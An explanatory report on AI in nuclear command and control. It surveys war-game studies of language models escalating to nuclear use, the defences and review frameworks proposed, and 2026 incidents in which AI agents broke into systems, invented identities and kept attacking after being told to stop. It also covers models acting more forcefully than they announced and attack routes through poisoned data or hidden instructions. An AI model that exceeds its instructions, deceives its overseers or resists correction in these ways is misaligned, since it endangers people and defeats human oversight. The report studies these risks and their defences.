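In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, opposes letting AI choose targets or decide on nuclear use, but wants the Pentagon to use it to predict how an enemy would react. He gives the example of asking a model what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons.

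| Possible Chinese response | Chance in Peters's illustration |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear strike on the US base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several. Peters argues that if AI can predict an enemy's behaviour better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

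Testing whether it can is difficult. Weather forecasters can check thousands of predictions against what happened, but the United States has never attacked a Chinese naval base, so there are no outcomes to check. By the rule of thumb used earlier for classifiers, showing that the chance of a strike on Hawaii was no higher than 2 per cent would take about 150 comparable crises without one. The figures could therefore look precise without being reliable, and a commander under pressure might give them more weight than the judgment of an adviser who admits to being unsure.

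A model could still be useful without producing percentages. It might suggest a Chinese response that the planners had missed, and they could then judge whether it was plausible. This use would draw on the model's broad training data without requiring anyone to trust its forecasts.

Despite their headlines, Peters and the arms control organisations partly agree. Peters approvingly quotes Shanahan's view, published by the Arms Control Association, that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, accepts that AI could reduce false alarms if it supports human judgment rather than replacing it.

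Shanahan and Peters disagree mainly about using AI for advice. Shanahan considered the language models of 2025 too unreliable and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds into nuclear decisions, while Peters wants to use such models during the most dangerous moments of a war. Models have improved since Shanahan wrote, but nobody has a record of real nuclear crises to test them against, so researchers have had to use simulated ones. Peters himself cites a study in which AI models used nuclear weapons in most of the simulated crises.

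## What language models do when given nuclear decisions in simulations

Researchers put language models in simulated nuclear crises and record the models' choices. In some studies the models almost never used nuclear weapons, while in another at least one side used them in nearly every game. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers designed the tests.

### Early war games and forbidden actions

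In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran war games in which language models made decisions for invented countries without human supervision. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can increase military escalation and nuclear risks, study says*. In each game, which covered 14 time steps, the models could choose actions ranging from peaceful ones, such as negotiations, to nuclear attack. The researchers scored the severity of these actions, and every model's score rose for at least part of the game, even when the scenario began without a conflict. Nuclear choices were rare but did occur. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old.

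In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent with a mission would take a catastrophic action on its own initiative. They ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some agents took the catastrophic action, and some deceived others. Models with stronger reasoning were often more likely to do so. Because the team designed the scenarios to create conflicts between being helpful, harmless and honest, the results show that this behaviour can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

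The team also tested whether an agent would take the catastrophic action without permission. This test used only GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with 1,000 runs per scenario. GPT-4o nearly always obeyed the written prohibition, violating it between zero and eight times in each condition.

### Payne's crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports the best-known experiment. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

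On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The software gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. Full conventional war was 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, and the all-out nuclear attack was 1,000.

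These numbers determined who was winning. In simplified form,

territory gained by A ∝ action of A − action of B,

so the more forceful side gained ground. A lead of five points ended the game. Nine games had no deadline other than a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents stepped back after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

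GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when games had a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its appearances. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and reached that level in all of them. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it chose a tactical nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

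Payne suggests that OpenAI trained the model to avoid escalation, which gave it a high threshold for escalating that a deadline could still overcome. He acknowledges that he cannot prove this from outside the company. He also cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them, since two of the four deadline scenarios involved a threat to the nation's existence. The mineral contest helps separate the two because its stakes were only economic and technological.

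### What the 95 per cent counts

News reports widely quoted a figure of 95 per cent from Payne's games, but sources defined it differently. King's College London said the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one tactical nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 matches. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, took it as the share of games in which at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling.

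The confusion is understandable, because the figure appears twice in Payne's paper with two meanings.

| What happened in the game | Games |
|---|---|
| At least one side used nuclear signalling | 21 of 21 |
| Both sides used nuclear signalling | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| At least one side reached 450 or higher, labelled "tactical use" | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| At least one side reached 850 or higher, labelled "strategic threat" | 16 of 21 (76%) |

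*Counts worked out from the percentages in Payne's paper.*

Nuclear signalling starts with an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration", which is milder than a threat to strike. The second 95 per cent figure is closer to what the headlines reported, but its range, from 450 upwards, includes two options, at 850 and 950, in which a country threatens or prepares an attack on cities without carrying it out. Three times in the tournament, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Fewer than 20 games may therefore have included a nuclear explosion.

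Full strategic attack was much rarer, happening only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the game's accident rule, which gave any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder. In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen 950, the last step before all-out attack, so any accident would have led to one. In the other it had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes at 725, and the accident moved it up the maximum three steps. Payne's overall figures still count both as strategic war by GPT-5.2.

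### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test that uses single questions instead of games. It has 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation in a crisis, and 25 each on arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to respond to another state's nuclear programme. Two specialists in international relations based the scenarios on academic research and records of past crises, and removed details that would identify a particular case.

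The team then put real countries in the position of the state seeking advice and added sentences that raised the pressure in some versions. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each one five times:

9,514 × 8 × 5 = 380,560 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time because models can favour options in certain positions.

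The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of their escalation responses, ranging from zero for Claude to 1.9 per cent for Gemini. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The answers were often unstable. The researchers measured this with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

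α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. On escalation, the models scored between 0.46 and 0.78.

| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Change in nuclear share under added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | No clear change |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | +8.3 points |
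| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | No clear change |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% | No clear change |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | +4.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | +4.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | No clear change |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% | No clear change |

*Escalation results from Jensen and colleagues. The first two columns of figures are shares of prompts. The added sentences said that the state's survival was in danger and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response.*

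The country a model advised affected the results more than the added pressure did. Averaged across models, the nuclear share was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. The difference may not be bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

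A model's behaviour on one subject poorly predicted its behaviour on another. Gemini recommended against escalation more often than any other model, yet refused to cooperate in 69 per cent of its answers on arms control. The models almost always advised against building nuclear weapons. When asked about intervening against another state's programme, every model chose a middle level of intervention in most of its responses, though Claude chose no intervention in 48 per cent, more often than any other model.

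The main weakness is the multiple-choice format, which doesn't let models ask for more information or send a private message. When the team added "None of the above" to a sample of the prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation responses and 14 of 24 arms control responses. All 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. The benchmark also has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison.

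Jensen and colleagues work at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI. Stanford HAI (2024), an AI research institute, names Scale AI among the companies using language models to build decision-making systems for the US military, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. However, the team has released its scenarios, prompts and responses for others to check.

### Newer models, prompts and rules

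These studies do not show whether newer models escalate less, because each used different scenarios and rules. Nuclear use was rare in the oldest study and in the benchmark, but common in Payne's games. Xu and colleagues found that stronger reasoning often increased the risk, which is a reason not to assume that progress will solve the problem. A proper test would run old and new models through the same scenarios.

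GPT-5.2 is a better comparison because it was tested in both Payne's games and the benchmark. In the benchmark, pressure raised its nuclear share by only 4.2 percentage points. In the games, a deadline took it from rarely reaching the level of nuclear use to always reaching it. Since the model was the same, the gap must come mainly from differences between the tests.

Part of the difference is in the counting. The benchmark counts individual answers, while Payne's headline figure counts a whole game if either side reaches the threshold once. An average game had about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be

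1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47, or 47 per cent.

A choice that looks very rare in the benchmark could therefore appear in almost half of all games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules and from each side reacting to the other. The rules gave territory to the more forceful side, and a threat against cities had its full effect only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers behind the options, but they could see how their territory changed after each turn.

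Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English.

These results don't show whether a model behaves differently when it believes an action is real. The researchers compared models, countries, deadlines and wording, but they didn't compare an exercise with a supposedly live system. They could do so by giving an agent the same crisis and tools twice, described once as a drill and once as real. The model might be more careful when told the crisis is real. Or it might behave well only when it suspects a test, which would make all such experiments less reassuring.

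### Objections and replies

One objection is that the models were playing a game and knew how to win it. GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric", which is sensible in a game, but a president would be unlikely to think about nuclear war that way. Payne agrees that his scenarios are artificial and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He uses the games to explore crises and to learn where models reason like people and where they do not. The objection weakens any claim about a model's goals, but it is less reassuring about an agent with real access, which could mistake a real crisis for a game and send a real order.

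The scenarios may also have invited escalation. In one, Payne told each side that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, Payne mentioned the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using these weapons, but then said that all options must be considered. Michaels, a scholar of nuclear strategy, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios when no one has used them in war since 1945. He wants scenario designers to include the political obstacles to nuclear use that leaders have faced in real crises.

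Payne replies that a familiar Cold War setting lets models draw on what they have learned about strategy. He had each model play both countries, and the models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so he concludes that the setting did not dictate the results. These differences show that the choice of model matters, but the scenarios could still have pushed every model towards escalation while leaving some more aggressive than others.

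He also questions whether history is as reassuring as it looks. People have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and we can study only crises that ended without their use. The taboo might break under pressure that no leader has yet faced, but a simulation with no human players cannot show that it would.

Human players might escalate just as much under the same rules. The closest comparison is a US-China war game by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That game had no nuclear options, so it can't be used to estimate how often experts would have used nuclear weapons. Payne calls his models' rates of nuclear use "remarkably high" by historical standards, but historical leaders were not competing for points. No officers or officials have played his games, so nobody knows how much of the 95 per cent is specific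 to AI.

Jensen and colleagues left out human answers because experts disagree sharply, so a fair comparison would need answers from a wide range of experts. They list this comparison as future work, but it should be a priority because the benchmark can currently show only which models are more forceful than others, not whether any model is too forceful.

No military is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and the closest reported uses are testing and advice. According to Stanford HAI, the US military reportedly began testing how well five language models could plan in a simulated conflict in 2023. Jensen and colleagues argue that models can still shape the assessments and options that leaders see. The benchmark is more relevant to this advisory role than Payne's games are, because its models recommended actions to a state instead of acting for it. However, it did not measure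 whether a person would follow the recommendations.

### An agent that can reach launch controls

In these simulations, the researchers listed a catastrophic action among the options, so the models could select it without having to gain access to anything. The results therefore do not show whether an agent maintaining a communications network would look for a way to launch a weapon, or could find one. They also cannot be used to estimate how likely a real system would be to launch one, because it would have different instructions, tools and safeguards.

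The experiments are more useful for judging whether a military could rely on an agent that already had the power to launch to restrain itself. GPT-5.2 would have looked safe to a tester who used only Payne's open-ended games. DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42 per cent of the escalation prompts, so it could pass a test and then fail the same one. An officer who monitored an agent's stated plans could also be misled. In 60 to 70 per cent of cases at the higher levels of Payne's ladder, Claude took more forceful action than it had announced, although the game allowed and rewarded deception.

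An instruction not to launch would help, but GPT-4o's few violations suggest that it would not be enough. Suppose an agent ignores such an instruction once in every 1,000 opportunities, a rate chosen only for illustration. If the opportunities are independent, the chance of at least one violation in the next 1,000 is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

In the simulation, the prohibition was only text, so nothing else stopped the agent once it ignored that text. With a real weapon, an agent without the code would still have to get past the lock and the crew. If the military gave it the code and a direct connection to the launcher, the agent's obedience might be the only safeguard left.

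## Seizing or misusing the controls through an AI system, and the defences

An AI system connected to nuclear controls could lead to misuse in four ways. An outsider could break into it, an insider could give it instructions, a lawful leader could use it to bypass people who might refuse an order, or the system could go beyond its instructions. Even effective defences against hackers may do nothing to stop a lawful leader from misusing the system.

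| Route to misuse | Barrier the AI system removes | Barriers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider breaks in | The need to reach a weapon, or to deceive several people one at a time | Codes the system does not hold, crews, locks |
| An insider instructs it | The need for accomplices and for skills outside the insider's own job | A second approver, codes held elsewhere |
| A lawful leader bypasses people | Officers and crews who could refuse or delay | Advisers, and anyone whose help the leader still needs |
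| The system exceeds its instructions | The need for a person who intends harm | Networks, codes and people outside the system's reach |

The remaining barriers exist only if the military has not automated them too. If an AI system holds the codes and can operate the launchers, very few of the barriers in the right-hand column are left.

### Outsiders and insiders

An outsider who takes over an AI system gains whatever access it has, along with the trust that staff place in it. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes several ways this could happen. An attacker might corrupt the system's training data, tamper with its code, or hide instructions in material it reads. This could distort warnings or leak secrets, and staff might not notice because large models are so hard to inspect.

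The easiest target may be the information that leaders see. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) compares attacks on different parts of a nuclear network. Modern warning systems have many sensors, so false data from one should stand out. Command centres are few and have few links, so they are very hard to reach, but losing them would be disastrous. Schneider is most worried about false data in the centres that merge and process intelligence. Operators there may not understand the software well enough to find the error, and a small manipulation could make them distrust everything on their screens. An intruder could therefore cause chaos without forging a launch order.

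An insider has legitimate access but normally needs help. The two-person rule requires a second trained person to be present whenever anyone handles a weapon, and different people plan a strike, write the order and send it. An AI agent that could do all three would let one disloyal officer act alone. The best remaining barrier is a second person who has to approve the action separately. Investigators could use logs to identify the officer afterwards, which might deter some people, but a missile cannot be recalled after launch.

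### Audits of nuclear weapons cybersecurity

The best public evidence on the defences of the American weapons complex comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its contractors against six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risks and monitoring them continuously. NNSA had fully adopted four of the six practices for ordinary computers, including those used to design weapons, and its contractors had fully adopted three. NNSA had fully adopted none of them for factory equipment, and it had no strategy for cyber threats to the electronics inside weapons. Three of the seven contractors did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' security.

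GAO's follow-up report, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), found that NNSA was still trying to list the systems it had to protect. NNSA estimated that it might have hundreds of thousands of pieces of digitally controlled equipment, and its Kansas City factory alone had about 46,000. By May 2023, only the Nevada site had examined all the systems behind its most important capability and worked out how to reduce the risks to them. While taking a hypothetical weapon through its life cycle, NNSA also discovered that it had no realistic model of the cyber threats to its weapons.

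Old technology gives the current arsenal some protection. NNSA officials told GAO that today's weapons generally contain few digital parts at risk, but that designs due to enter service after 2030 may contain more. The protection may therefore shrink as the United States modernises its weapons.

GAO has since marked all nine of its 2022 recommendations as implemented, several because of a directive that NNSA issued in September 2024. This is progress, but most of the recommendations concerned plans, responsibilities and contracts, so completing them does not show that a skilled attacker would fail. The audits covered warheads, laboratories and factories, but did not test the military's network for carrying launch orders.

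### How the fear of hacking can lead to automation

A government that expects hackers to cut its communications might give a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game in which players considered this option. The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six people, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state disputing a border region with an equally strong neighbour. About 15 per cent of the players described themselves as cyber experts and 16 per cent as nuclear experts.

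The researchers randomly told each team whether it had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, and whether the neighbour had a similar weapon to use against it. Teams first responded to an uprising that the neighbour had stirred up, then to a more serious crisis in which the neighbour had invaded and was preparing its nuclear forces.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
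|---|---|---|
| It could disable the neighbour's forces, and its own were safe | 41% | 21% |
| Each side could disable the other's forces | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour could disable its opponent's forces | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side could disable the other's forces | 28% | 0% |

*Results from Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer. No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis.*

Teams with vulnerable communications did not follow the pattern many strategists expect, in which a state strikes first before it loses the ability to strike at all. Among players whose side was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. The more dangerous teams were those with a cyber weapon and no such weakness. In the second crisis, 82 per cent of them used the weapon, often as part of a wider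 attack on the neighbour's nuclear forces. About 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway.

Vulnerability also caused harm less directly, by leading some teams to decide to protect their ability to retaliate by automating it or giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders. One team ordered those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under that plan, a hacker who only disabled a network could have started a nuclear war.

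Schneider and colleagues write that "many" teams chose delegation or automation but do not give a number. The nuclear-use figures also rest on few cases, since 21 per cent would be about six teams if the four groups were about equal in size. The teams faced no live opponent, and the researchers deliberately gave them an unrealistically powerful cyber weapon. The game is therefore better evidence that leaders might find automation attractive than of how often they would choose it.

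### Using automation to avoid a refusal

The people who carry out a president's launch order can refuse it, question it or delay it. If a machine does their work, the president no longer needs their cooperation. Locks on the weapons do not prevent this, because a lawful order comes with the codes to open them.

A leader could avoid some of these people without automating launchers. A leader who wants a new strike plan normally has to ask military planners, who may object or warn others. An AI system could write the plan instead. This would remove the planners, who know the most about what the leader intends, and leave launch crews, who know far less, to decide whether to carry out the plan.

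As far as the public record shows, no missile crew has ever received a genuine order to launch a nuclear missile, so nobody knows how many would refuse one. The American voting rule makes refusal by land-based crews fairly weak. Since a squadron launches if two of its five crews turn their keys, at least four crews would have to refuse. Each crew has two officers, and either can hold back. If each officer refuses with probability r, independently of the others, then

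chance that a crew refuses: c = 1 − (1 − r)²

chance that the squadron does not launch: 5c⁴(1 − c) + c⁵.

If r is 10 per cent, the officers stop the launch only 0.6 per cent of the time. This rises to 20 per cent if r is 30 per cent, and to 63 per cent if r is 50 per cent. These values of r are invented, and real officers' decisions would not be independent, because they have the same training and receive the same message. The example still suggests that crews are a useful safeguard mainly against an order that seems wrong to a large share of them.

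Senior officers are a stronger check. If one officer at the command centre has to pass on the order, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the officer will refuse, there is the same chance of stopping the order, at least until somebody replaces that officer. Even a short delay may give advisers time to reach the president. Even if nobody refuses, a leader who expects awkward questions has a reason to consult people before giving the order.

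The war game offers a small example of this restraint. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. This shows how a group can stop someone whom a machine would have obeyed, but it is weak evidence about real officers, who do not sit in a cabinet and can face severe punishment for disobedience.

The military has good reasons to want orders carried out reliably. An enemy that expects crews to refuse might think it could attack and escape retaliation. A crew underground cannot see the radar, so its doubts may be badly informed. There is also a democratic objection to letting unelected officers overrule an elected president. Finally, officers might refuse to answer a real attack that a prompt response would have limited.

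These arguments justify training crews to respond quickly, but they are weak arguments for replacing crews with machines. In the example with a 10 per cent refusal rate, the squadron still launches 99.4 per cent of the time, so a machine would add less than one percentage point of reliability. Automation would add more if an attack had killed the crews or cut their communications, but spare command posts and extra radio links would also help in that case and would keep people involved. If so many officers were likely to refuse that the deterrent became unreliable, their reluctance might be a sign that the order was bad, but it could also mean that they could not bring themselves to carry out a justified one.

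The case for keeping people in the launch process is strongest when no attack is under way, because there is no need to launch within minutes and officers are most likely to question an order for an unprovoked nuclear strike. Even if a government promised to automate only retaliation, the machine would identify an attack only from its data and settings, so a leader who could change those settings could use it to strike first.

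Schneider writes that a state keeps its command centres few partly to prevent "rogue military or political officials" from launching weapons, and accepts that this makes the centres easier for an enemy to destroy. Automated retaliation would make the loss of a command centre matter less, but it could also give a rogue political leader the freedom to launch that this arrangement was meant to deny.

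### AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

An AI system that acts beyond its instructions can cause harm without anyone intending it. Background checks and the threat of prison do not affect such a system. In 2026, AI companies and government testers disclosed a series of cases in which agents exceeded their instructions on the open internet.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported further disclosures made on a single day in August, including one about an agent that had broken into a real website. *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents took those 19 actions in the British government's tests.

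Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the agent that invented identities to get malicious code approved in those British tests, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Its task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it turned to a real software project and pressured its maintainer. Anthropic's review found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". The model persisted even when the company told it it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. This may be the most useful detail in the disclosures for a military, because plans to supervise an agent usually depend on it stopping when told to.

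Some of the other cases were minor. In July a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the message as spam. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had made crude attempts to hack a Canadian government archive in May and June. The attempts apparently failed, and Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were.

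All these incidents involved civilian systems that agents could reach over the internet, so they are not direct evidence about isolated nuclear networks, which have different equipment, guards and procedures. Critics quoted by the Associated Press also blame many of the incidents on poor security at the AI companies, and a nuclear command should have better security than a software test. The disclosures do show that capable agents sometimes ignore the limits of a task, and that developers can be wrong about how well they have isolated those agents. Anthropic said its newer models were less likely to take such destructive actions, but that is a weak assurance for a system that could reach a weapon.

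An AI agent could also interfere with a legitimate order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that a participant at a February 2025 workshop raised the idea that an agent might take over a nuclear system and prevent a launch. A government that suspected this could happen would no longer trust its own deterrent.

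### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to unlocking or firing circuits | A launch by the AI system itself, whoever is instructing it | People may act on its bad advice |
| One-way data link | Commands from the AI system to the network that supplies its data | False data can still reach the AI system |
| Codes held elsewhere | Unlocking by an insider or an AI system without the code | A valid order brings the code with it |
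| Two approvals based on independent information | One dishonest approver or one false display | Both sources may be wrong |
| Non-digital components | Remote tampering with those parts | Someone may reach them in person, or deceive the operator |

Not connecting the AI system to the weapon is the most valuable of these defences, because it does not depend on the system behaving well. The 2025 workshop report recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts of NC3, such as launch authority. Participants also proposed an "air gap", meaning no network connection, to keep AI agents from spreading into other systems. Staff still have to carry software and data across an air gap, and can accidentally bring in something harmful.

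A one-way data link is less restrictive. In a common design, the sending side has only a transmitter and the receiving side has only a receiver. A warning network could use such a link to send copies of its radar data to an AI system. The AI system could show its conclusions to an officer on a screen but would have no physical means of sending anything back to the network. Because the limit is in the hardware, an agent cannot remove it by changing a setting. However, a one-way link that carried an AI system's output into the launch network would protect the AI system and leave the weapons exposed.

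Two human approvals are worth much less if both people rely on the same AI summary. Suppose there is a false warning, and an officer reading the AI display has a 20 per cent chance of believing it, while an officer reading a separate radar feed has a 5 per cent chance. If their judgments are independent, both will believe it with a probability of

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

If both officers read the AI display and react the same way, the chance is 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the second officer should reach a conclusion before seeing the AI's. In the United States, the two officers could confirm or dispute a warning without gaining a veto over the president.

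Non-digital parts and manual procedures give a hacker less to attack. Schneider recommends planning for manual operation, so that a force can keep working when its digital systems fail. But people can take over only if they have kept the necessary skills, and participants in the 2025 workshop worried that staff who rely on AI would gradually lose them. Returning entirely to older equipment is also unrealistic and would give up the faster and richer warning information that digital sensors provide.

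When nuclear and conventional forces share a network, an enemy fighting a conventional war may hit nuclear communications by accident. Separate networks reduce that risk, but an enemy can then tell exactly which system to attack. Schneider argues that the temptation to launch a deliberate first strike is greatest when a separate nuclear network depends on a few large centres. The safest design is a separate network with many small centres and many routes between them, but it is also the most expensive and the least efficient.

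### One false recommendation in two systems

In a hypothetical attack, an intruder puts false launch data into a warning network. An AI system combines the data with other reports, warns that 200 missiles are on their way, and recommends launching a counterattack before they land.

In a system without barriers, the AI sends its assessment to the president and to the two officers who must confirm it. Both officers read the same summary and agree within seconds. The president chooses one of the options the AI has prepared. The AI then retrieves the codes, writes the message and sends it to automated launchers. Once the officers have agreed, only the president's doubts could prevent the launch.

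With the barriers in place, the AI receives its data through a one-way link and can only display its recommendation. One officer reads it, while another who has not seen it checks the original satellite and radar feeds, which show no missiles. The president hears about the disagreement along with the recommendation, and so has a good reason to wait. If the president does give an order, people still have to send it and turn the keys.

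The barriers could still fail if the intruder has also corrupted the separate feeds, or if the president trusts the AI more than the officer who disagrees. In either case, the president could give a valid order.

Different barriers matter if the recommendation is malicious. An insider who tells the AI to send a launch order will fail in the protected system, because the AI has neither the codes nor a connection to the launchers. The locks and the one-way link won't stop a president who asks the AI for a pretext to strike first, since they aren't meant to. The second officer can still report that no attack is under way, and the people who send the order and turn the keys can refuse, but the system without barriers has nobody in these roles.

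### Fail-safe reviews and a risk framework

Somebody has to check that these barriers exist and still work after each software update. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, calls for "fail-safe reviews" in every country with nuclear weapons. These are regular, independent examinations of nuclear and related systems, meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible.

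The group argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier safety reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. It also says that promising to keep a human in the loop is not enough, because AI already supports intelligence analysis and targeting. A review would therefore have to cover more than the launch network. It would also need people from both fields, because most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

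The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a standard test for each new use of AI in US warhead maintenance or NC3. At a minimum, testers would measure how often a system invents false information when given data like those it would handle in service. They would also watch how operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the system and its operators. Uses that could directly affect a decision to escalate would face stricter oversight than uses such as modelling how warheads age.

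Under the proposal, several defence offices and NNSA would write the framework, and the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would apply it. The AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates warhead decisions between the Departments of Defense and Energy. The council's current members know about weapons and policy, but none is there specifically to represent AI.

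The framework would fill a gap, since participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no American guidance or measurements for judging proposed uses of AI in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists also wants officials to compare each proposal with alternatives that don't use AI. For example, a change in doctrine might give a president more time with less risk than AI would.

Strategic Command would help judge systems it wants to use, which is a weakness of the plan. The command understands the working conditions best, but it also has a reason to approve tools that make its job easier. The independent reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants would be a useful check, even if most of their findings had to stay secret.

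Neither proposal deals fully with a lawful leader who wants to prevent anyone from refusing a launch order. Such a launch would be deliberate and authorised, so it falls outside the group's definition of what a fail-safe review should prevent. A system could pass the review and still let one person launch alone, unless the reviewers also had to report how many people could stop an order and what they would know at the time.

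## Laws and agreements on human control of nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control their nuclear weapons. Their statements cover different steps between a warning and an explosion, few are legally binding, and other countries have no agreed way to verify them.

### American, British and French commitments

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. This is one of the broadest promises any nuclear state has made, because "informing" covers the warnings and intelligence that leaders see. The promise is political, and any of the three could withdraw it. They also did not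 define "critical" or "involvement", so an officer who glances at a computer's summary before forwarding it is arguably involved.

In June 2022, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. This wording puts political leaders in charge, whereas most other statements would accept any human. That October, the Biden administration promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. A later president can replace the review, but the Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026, adding "in all cases" and leaving out the word "critical".

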